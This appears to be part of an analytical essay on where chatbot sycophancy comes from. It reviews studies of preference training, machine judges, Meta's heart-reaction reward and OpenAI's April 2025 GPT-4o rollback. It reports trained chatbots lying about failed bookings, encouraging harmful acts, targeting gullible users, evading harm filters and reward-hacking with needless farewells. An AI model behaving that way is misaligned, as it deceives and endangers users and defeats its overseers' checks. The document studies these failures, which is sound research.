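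A modest preference in the data can have a large effect in training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 59% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points in reward. Suppose a model initially writes an agreeable and a less agreeable reply equally often, and agreeability alone accounts for this lead. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a fully optimized model would write the agreeable reply about 35 times as often as the other. With β at 1, the ratio would be only 1.4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these human choices, so their figures describe the incentive for agreeable replies but don't show how training would change a model.

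### Sycophancy before preference training

If human preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before they learn from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* on three families of open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The models' developers had released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training.

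The researchers gave each checkpoint three tests, each of which captures a different kind of sycophancy:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user argues for a wrong one, sometimes with invented evidence.
- The opinion test, from a 2023 paper by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a user who has described her background and beliefs. A score of 50% is neutral.
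- ELEPHANT measures how often a model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a questionable assumption, mostly in requests for advice.

The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses. "Final" is the released model, which for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had gone through a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
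|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

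After fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five. Fine-tuning added between 27 and 35 points on ELEPHANT, the test closest to the quarrels and personal plans in opinion-laden conversations, and accounted for almost all of the rise on that test.

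The 92% figure understates the later stages' effect on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50%, not zero. Measured in points above 50, fine-tuned Tülu 3 scored 83% as high as it did after preference training, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 scored 68% as high as the final model. Most of OLMo 3's later increase came in its last stage, after preference training had ended.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and took the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Then they measured how far each training example moved the model's activity in that direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

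This score probably doesn't measure sycophancy alone. The highest-scoring data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 included one word problem about a Mr Johnson weighing his cattle and another about him taking his children to the pool. Neither has a user to flatter. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to feature named people and cheerful words, so the score may partly reflect tone. They also found that preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three families. Preference training therefore did push towards whatever the score measures, even though the tests found little overall effect.

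### How much a model yields, and on which questions

A larger study suggests that preference training can matter even when average scores barely change. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks 30 open models from 10 families, including OLMo and Tülu, through 741 checkpoints. It uses 240 short moral accounts, including one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had already given it. The user then stated the opposite opinion, questioned the answer or made a neutral remark, and the model gave its verdict again.

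Models sometimes change their verdicts even after a neutral remark, so Huang and Cai counted only the additional changes caused by the user's opinion. In OLMo 3, this effect rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction data late in pre-training. In Apertus, a Swiss model, it stayed low until fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Most models already yielded to users before fine-tuning. Between the pre-trained and final versions, the effect typically changed by 11 points, increasing in some models and decreasing in others.

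But the questions on which a model yielded most were largely determined after pre-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in each final model from its earlier checkpoints, after accounting for verdicts the model tended to change even without pressure. Using the pre-trained version typically reduced the remaining prediction error by only 3%. Using fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 reduced it by between 39% and 89%, and using versions that had also gone through preference training generally reduced it more. For the standard OLMo 3 chatbot, the reduction rose from 53% after fine-tuning to 92% after preference training.

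Two models with the same starting point can therefore end up with different weaknesses. On the peanut question, Hermes 3 had a 12% chance of changing its verdict without a contrary opinion and a 94% chance with one. For Meta's own chatbot, which was built on the same pre-trained model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

Later checkpoints should predict the final model better in any case, because less training separates them from it. Huang and Cai also acknowledge that the data, the training method and the amount of training changed together from stage to stage, so they can't tell which one caused the pattern. Their result still shows a limit of average scores, since a preference stage could make a model give in to users less on arithmetic and more on how people treat their friends without changing its average.

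### Whose judgments trained these models

These findings support a serious objection to premise 6. Many researchers, and OpenAI in its diagnosis of the GPT-4o update, have traced sycophancy to training on preferences. But if models are already about as sycophantic after fine-tuning as they will get, a company that removed user ratings from the later stages would still have a sycophantic chatbot. Yang and colleagues also conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are.

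That conclusion depends on whose preferences the models learned. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a method in which four models answered each prompt and GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, following instructions, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from those with lower averages.

They made some other pairs without a judge. GPT-4o relaxed one of a prompt's requirements, and the answer to the altered prompt became the rejected reply because it no longer met the original requirements. They report no human judgments in the preference data. Chatbot users supplied some of the prompts, through WildChat, but GPT-4o's scores determined which answers were better in the judged pairs.

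Cost helps explain this choice. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's judgments for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, a small fraction of Lambert's estimate for a contract with human annotators. The Tülu team also replaced both the replies and the judgments in existing datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, with its own system's output, and found that models did better on benchmarks as a result.

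Nobody judged the replies in many of OLMo 3's preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers treated a 32-billion-parameter model's reply as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, assuming the larger model would usually be right. In a test on the version of OLMo 3 that reasons at length before answering, training it to imitate the larger model's replies lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it instead on the contrast between the two models' replies raised the score to 72.9.

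Yang and colleagues' list of datasets shows that the standard OLMo 3 chatbot also learned from pairs that a language model had judged. It also shows that SmolLM3's two preference datasets were the Tülu 3 mixture and a version of it with replies from models of the same two sizes as those OLMo 3's developers used.

The preference data for these three families came from machine judges or from rules for building pairs, not from the ratings of users of deployed chatbots. Yang and colleagues' tests show that sycophancy can develop without direct training on user ratings, but not how much those ratings would add. GPT-4o's four scoring criteria for Tülu 3 included honesty and truthfulness, while users aren't asked to rate either when they click a thumbs-up icon. A preference stage with such a judge might well leave sycophancy unchanged where one based on thumbs-ups would increase it.

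Human preferences may also have entered these models indirectly, through fine-tuning. Tülu 3's fine-tuning data includes GPT-4 replies from WildChat and many replies written by GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained both models partly on human judgments, so a model that imitates their replies may learn a tendency to agree that human raters had rewarded. Even the pre-trained version of OLMo 3 may have been influenced this way, because its later pre-training data included Tülu 3's fine-tuning conversations and reasoning written by Google's Gemini.

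Yang and colleagues recognise this problem but say they can't measure it because the companies don't publish their training data. As a first check, they scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies, using readers' votes to identify the preferred reply in each pair. The preferred reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in only 52% to 53% of pairs, and both kinds scored well below the models' own training data. But Reddit's voters were mostly reading answers to someone else's question, so their votes are weak evidence of how people rate answers to their own questions.

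Indirect influence can't explain all sycophancy. People often agree with one another in ordinary writing, so a model that learns to continue text will learn to continue agreement. The opinion test may also overstate sycophancy in pre-trained models. If a prompt describes a person with firm views and then asks a question, the model may answer in that person's voice.

The objection therefore refutes the claims that sycophancy requires user ratings and that removing them would cure it. It leaves open premise 6, which is about the effect of adding user ratings to a model's training. To test that premise, a developer would have to train separate copies of one fine-tuned model on thumbs-ups, annotators' choices and machine judgments, and compare the results.

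### Machine judges and user profiles

Machine judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. For each value, they had Claude write one set of grading rules that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. None of the rules mentioned sycophancy, but those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

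The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Llama model, one for each set of rules. After 1,000 steps, the copies whose rules emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those whose rules emphasised the opposite and 37.9% for a copy trained with neutral rules. The gap between emphasising a value and emphasising its opposite was in the same direction for all 20 values, and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

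The effect is small, and the researchers chose the values in order to find an effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. But the gap was still growing when training stopped, rising from about 1 point after 250 steps to 3 points after 1,000. A company that replaces user ratings with a machine judge can therefore reintroduce the same incentive through the judge's instructions, though it can read and revise them.

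Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models nearly 3,300 messages, each containing a doubtful claim from an invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

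The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Each model was the same with and without the profile, so new ratings can't have caused the change. Earlier training may, however, have made some models more responsive to profiles than others. The invented profiles were tidier than what a chatbot usually knows about a real person, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. But many commercial chatbots use stored information about their users, so the replies that people rate in ordinary use may already be more agreeable than those that annotators see.

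## What models learn when trained on user ratings

In two studies, researchers trained chatbots on users' approval and examined what changed. In one, a second language model played the users, and its ratings were the only reward. In the other, Meta added real users' heart reactions, at three weights, to training that already rewarded helpfulness and safety. Meta's study comes closer to a direct test of premise 6, because its models differed only in how much user approval counted. The simulation shows what happens when approval is the only reward, which no company could responsibly try on the public.

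### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues created four settings in which a chatbot could earn approval by behaving badly. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never encountered the same one twice.

The model that played the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what the user wanted. In therapy conversations about overspending, for example, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The researchers used the model's probability for each rating to calculate an average, so an even split between 7 and 8 gave a score of 7.5. Training then went in rounds:

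1. The chatbot talked with a new batch of users, and the second model rated its replies.
2. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and set the rest aside.
3. They trained the chatbot on the labelled conversations with KTO, the method that learns from marks on single replies.
4. They repeated these steps with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

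They derived the thumbs from scores because language models were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally, as real users do. The table shows what the chatbot learned in each setting when every user rewarded the bad behaviour.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence | To encourage it | 4.3 | 8.6 |
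| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skip medication | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | A user hints at her politics and asks for an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

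The starting model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained for safety. Its behaviour was acceptable at first, except for some of its action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

The four settings reward different behavior. In therapy talk and politics, the user already has a view and wants the chatbot to confirm it. Results from these two settings show that training on user ratings can produce extreme sycophancy, but not that it rewards changing anyone's mind.

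Action advice is closer to persuasion. In one conversation, a transplant patient wonders whether to skip a dose of his anti-rejection drug, and the trained chatbot suggests that he give himself a break. He skips the dose and says he feels free, and the chatbot congratulates him. To simulate such decisions, Williams and colleagues had a model estimate the probability that the user would act, then chose the outcome at random with that probability and added it to the conversation. Users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot therefore gained by influencing users, but only because the researchers had made the consequences pleasant, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

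The booking setting doesn't need that assumption. Any user would be pleased to hear that a restaurant has a table for her anniversary, and she can't know that the booking failed. Her approval depends entirely on a false belief that the reply gave her. The chatbot learned to lie even though the error messages included an instruction not to give false information. A real user would discover the lie when she arrived at the restaurant, but her thumbs-up could already be in the training data by then.

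### Why 2% of users can be enough

Many real users would reject a therapist who encouraged their gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded honest advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user, like the memory some commercial chatbots keep. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

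Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. To illustrate this, the researchers gave it two nearly identical cases of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The chatbot helped him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so, but told him to shout more when they described him as believing that its advice was infallible.

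Expected reward explains this result. If a share *p* of users is susceptible, the chatbot's average rating is:

average = *p* × (rating from susceptible users) + (1 − *p*) × (rating from other users)

Williams and colleagues report the ratings each group gave to three versions of the chatbot. The last column combines these ratings for *p* = 0.02.

| Chatbot | Susceptible users | Other users | Average with 2% susceptible |
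|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only with susceptible users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone would do very badly, because the 98% of users who aren't susceptible would rate it 1.42. The chatbot that learned to tell users apart scored 2.2 points higher than the original with susceptible users and no lower with the rest, who never saw its harmful replies. This raised the overall average by only 0.04. The gain would shrink if susceptible users were rarer, but it would not become a loss.

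The argument depends on how well the chatbot can identify susceptible users. If it had to treat everyone alike, the ratings in the first two rows imply that encouragement would raise its average rating only if more than 55% of users were susceptible. The same threshold applies to the probability that a particular user is susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue would have to be about 61 times as common among them as among others to raise the probability that far. A note that a user treats the chatbot's advice as infallible could easily be that informative, but a slightly needy tone in an opening message probably isn't.

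Follow-up experiments replaced the notes on character with other clues. When susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the pattern even faster. It had more difficulty when the only clues were subtle differences in the opening messages, or when the openings were identical and it had to learn from the user's next message. In those two versions, it gave harmful replies to 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others. But in all these follow-ups, half of the users were susceptible, so a clue only had to be about 1.25 times as common among them. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from faint clues.

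User ratings are riskier than annotators' judgments partly because the user who rates a reply also reveals a lot about herself, so a model can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who hold their own conversations with the model are a partial exception, since what they write could give it similar clues.

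### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one test of toxic language. The first sycophancy test consists of quiz questions, sometimes with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The second measures whether a chatbot's feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

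| Chatbot | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In tests, the chatbot that encouraged 2% of its users to harm themselves or others looked no worse than the original. The tests didn't resemble the situations that triggered this behaviour, and they included no notes describing a gullible user. They would probably have detected a general willingness to agree, but this chatbot had learned to agree only with certain people.

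The fourth chatbot was trained on the same ratings and on examples from datasets of human safety judgments. These examples did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved its test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The researchers also tried filtering the ratings by having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and veto those it classified as harmful. In some versions it answered yes or no, with or without a long list of principles. In another it graded harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best, and it failed in two ways.

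In conversations about therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The replies that remained were borderline. A reply that tells a lorry driver his smoking is understandable may pass the filter and earn a better rating than one that urges him to quit. If training repeatedly favours the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, the chatbot can start to give replies that the filter would catch.

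In the booking setting, the filter blocked the lies, and the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking system failed, the filtered chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested that she try a shorter film or a trailer first. Williams and colleagues had told the filter that users couldn't see error messages and that hiding errors counted as deception, but it still missed many such replies. Users eventually discover that a table was never booked, but may never suspect anything if the chatbot talks them out of booking.

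Searching a model's reasoning for open admissions of bad intent may be a weak safeguard. The researchers asked a chatbot trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible to write out its reasoning privately before replying. The text almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated an intention to exploit her. It also may not reflect how the model actually arrives at its reply.

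### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to approve of, so their experiment can't test premise 5. The experiment assumes that some people reward harmful replies and shows how training on those rewards changes a chatbot. A simulated user told that it likes hearing that overspending is fine will approve of that advice every time. A real person may feel uneasy about the advice, ask her husband, or not rate the reply. The booking tool also failed in every conversation, which gave the chatbot far more practice at hiding errors than it would get in an ordinary product.

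The researchers reply that their conclusions hold even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. People may reward validation, judge a response before its consequences appear, or fail to see what the chatbot did. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. This argument is fairly convincing for therapy talk, where they tested a 2% minority, and for booking, where anyone could make the user's mistake. It is weaker for action advice, because they didn't test whether the chatbot could pick out the few people for whom a harmful choice would feel good.

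Some evidence from real users supports this. Anthropic's study of Claude found that conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs or actions received above-average approval, but it did not show that the replies caused the approval. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on annotators' feedback became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They think this experiment likely understates the effect of training on user ratings, because a model knows less about annotators than about users.

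They also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to seriously harm themselves or others had occurred on some of the few services publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests that the optimisation may have contributed, but there are other explanations. The services offer companionship, which may attract more isolated people, and other companies may use similar feedback without disclosing it.

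Nobody has run the experiment with real people. It would be hard to justify because it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot to the public and rewarding it for whatever users liked, including in conversations about addiction and violence.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues used live traffic from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether new users would still be active one to two weeks later. Thumbs-ups also predicted that people would return, and thumbs-downs predicted that they would leave.

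The reward model P[Love] estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. It is a small Llama model trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, the examples were chosen so that 10% had one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scores the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates in live tests.

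A single mark rates one reply without comparing it with another. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these marks was only about 3% less accurate at picking preferred replies than one trained on the full pairs. This small loss was measured with annotators' judgments, so it doesn't account for how users choose which replies to mark.

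The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from expert annotators, but the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four replies and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

Finally, they ran an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigned users to different versions of the model and compared how the users behaved. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

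| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is well established, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%. The smaller gain could be anywhere from under 1% to 19%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

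Han and colleagues report a 16% drop in helpfulness at the higher weight, but this percentage has no clear meaning because the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, the figure is about 52%. The loss in helpfulness was therefore real but moderate, and the researchers considered the lower weight a healthy balance.

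#### Cheerfulness and goodbyes

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When one user mentioned a bad day, the version without the heart reward offered to talk and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. A reply that P[Love] scored higher made the same offer but ended with reassurance and a list of resources. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which overlap with conversations full of opinions.

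The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with weight 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell, and the version with weight 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues call the needless farewells reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without serving the score's purpose. A heart at the end of a good conversation is a sign of satisfaction, but ending a conversation early doesn't satisfy the user.

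The goodbyes can't account for much of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, increasing the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the total by only about 2%. The remaining 26 points must have come from elsewhere, probably the warmer tone. Most of what the training changed was harder to spot than the farewells, which stood out because they were absurd.

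P[Love] also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies. Users did give hearts to answers they believed were correct, but a reward model trained on those hearts can learn only what looked correct to users. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was useful mainly for improving tone and style. It also sometimes penalised proper refusals. Filtering the data barely reduced this problem, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

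A warmer tone may itself reduce accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while preserving their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11.9 when the user had mentioned feeling sad. Models fine-tuned on cold rewrites of the same replies did about as well as before, or better. The experiment used no user ratings, so it shows a risk of training for warmth by any method. Unlike Meta's chatbot, these models also had no helpfulness reward to restrain them.

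### Whether users are better judges than annotators

Han and colleagues argue that the people who use a popular chatbot have diverse goals, circumstances and values, which often differ from those of annotators. In their view, a model trained on annotators' judgments learns what its makers think users should want, when the aim should be to provide "utility, delight, and trust" to the people who actually talk with it. They treat a heart from a user as a practical sign of satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

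On this view, if annotators rate a cheerful reply slightly below a plain one but users give it more hearts, the annotators may be wrong about what people want from a chatbot, and the lower helpfulness score isn't necessarily a loss. A user who wants company after a hard day knows better than an annotator whether the reply comforted her.

Hearts represent only part of what users think, because they cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A person who asks about a tax form may be just as satisfied without sending a heart. The researchers could predict hearts accurately, with a correlation of 0.95, but this doesn't show that hearts reflect what people value. The link between hearts and return visits is also hard to interpret. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, and people may keep returning because the chatbot helps them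 or because they have become dependent on it.

Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's character chatbots in a separate project, were more cautious about user signals. They experimented with predicting hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. Their main reward came from annotators' choices, whose quality they could control. They consider it an open question how to use user signals in reinforcement learning.

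In one study, annotators compared replies by how engaging they were. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement among real users, the best of them by 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. Annotators can therefore help produce chatbots that users like if the annotators are instructed to judge for that. The disagreement between annotators and users may have more to do with what the company asks them to judge than with who they are.

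The case for training on user ratings is strongest for qualities that users have the final say on, such as whether a reply was pleasant, clear or suited to their purpose. It is weaker for whether the reply was true or the advice sound, because users may find that out only after they have rated it.

### Manipulation in one study, farewells in the other

Models trained on simulated user approval lied and encouraged drug use. When the approval came from real users, the models instead used exclamation marks and said goodbye early. Several differences between the studies could explain these different results.

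Williams and colleagues optimised for ratings much harder than Han and colleagues at Meta did. They trained until ratings stopped rising and examined the highest-rated version, whose average rating in therapy conversations was twice the original model's. Han and colleagues stopped at a modest weight on approval, and hearts rose only from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. Their reward model chose among four replies at a time, compared with 12 or 20 for the reward model that selected replies by predicted belief change. However, Meta also trained its chatbot on the chosen replies. More weight on approval brought more reward hacking, and the researchers saw repeated goodbyes at a weight of 0.3 but not at 0.1. An even higher weight would not necessarily have led to manipulation, as it could have made the chatbot more extremely cheerful instead.

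Meta's other rewards may have discouraged harmful replies. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts. The safety reward graded replies to prompts designed to provoke misconduct, while P[Love] graded replies to ordinary users. If the rewards had instead been combined in a weighted sum, a reply that encouraged theft would have lost points for safety even if it gained hearts. With separate prompts, protection in ordinary conversations depended on the chatbot carrying over what it had learned from the safety prompts. In the simulation, separate safety examples did little to prevent harm in therapy conversations, but those examples were fixed, whereas Meta's safety reward graded the chatbot's own new replies.

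The real signal was also weaker and less specific. In the simulation, every user rated every reply according to a fixed wish. The real hearts came from a small number of people who had many different motives but shared a liking for warmth and a habit of leaving a heart at the end of a conversation. P[Love] had about 100,000 hearted examples. If 2% came from vulnerable users, those 2,000 or so examples would be spread over every subject, and few would involve a dangerous plan. The reward model also received only the recent conversation, without the character notes that made susceptible users easy to identify in the simulation.

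The studies also looked for different things. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected harm and had GPT-4o-mini grade the conversations for lying, manipulation and encouragement of harmful acts. Han and colleagues counted hearts, scored helpfulness and safety on fixed prompts, measured how positive the tone was and read examples. They didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or decisions had changed. Their results are good evidence that a moderate reward for approval first changes a chatbot's manner, but don't rule out rarer effects.

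Reading a sample of replies works well for finding a habit that appears in 2.8% of them. But if a chatbot misled 2% of its users, and only in the one conversation in 20 where they ask about a risky decision, that would affect about 1 conversation in 1,000. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

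## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, trained partly on users' thumbs ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered people and endorsed bad plans. It explained the failure in two posts, a short one on 29 April and a much more detailed one on 2 May.

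### Rollout and rollback

According to OpenAI's May post, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they had expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

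Users had been sharing screenshots all weekend. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reported that one person told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another said it had praised them for getting angry at someone who asked for directions. A third user described steering a runaway trolley away from a toaster and into three cows and two cats. According to Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, the chatbot answered that this choice was not wrong, "just revealing". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, cited a Reddit user's plan to sell excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the plan genius and, according to the post's title, recommended spending $30,000 on it.

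These examples don't show how often the chatbot behaved this way, because people share the most absurd replies they get, and some users were deliberately baiting it by then. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case. But it accepted the general criticism, and the behavior it described was at least as serious as what most of the screenshots showed.

The fault was in the trained model, although the system prompt at first appeared to be the cause. An OpenAI employee wrote that the model had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison compared a leaked copy of the old prompt with the new one in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed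 that the phrase about vibes had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

According to the May post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, changes to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

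Almost every part of this explanation comes with a qualification:

| Suggested cause | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The changes in combination | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| A weaker primary reward signal | "We believe" |
| The thumbs signal | "Likely" amplified the shift towards agreement |
| Memory | Worsens sycophancy "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad effect |

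Changes that each pass testing alone can still fail when combined. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.15. The candid reply leads by 0.25 with any one change and by 0.10 with any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.05. A developer who tested the changes one at a time could have measured the smaller lead, but would not have seen the flattering reply overtake the candid one.

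Developers can find out which change mattered by running an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one of the changes and compare the results. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions. OpenAI has published no ablations for this update and hasn't said how heavily it weighted the thumbs signal, whereas Meta reported results for its heart reward at three weights. OpenAI also hasn't described the primary reward signal, so outsiders can't tell whether annotators, a machine judge or something else had been limiting the flattery.

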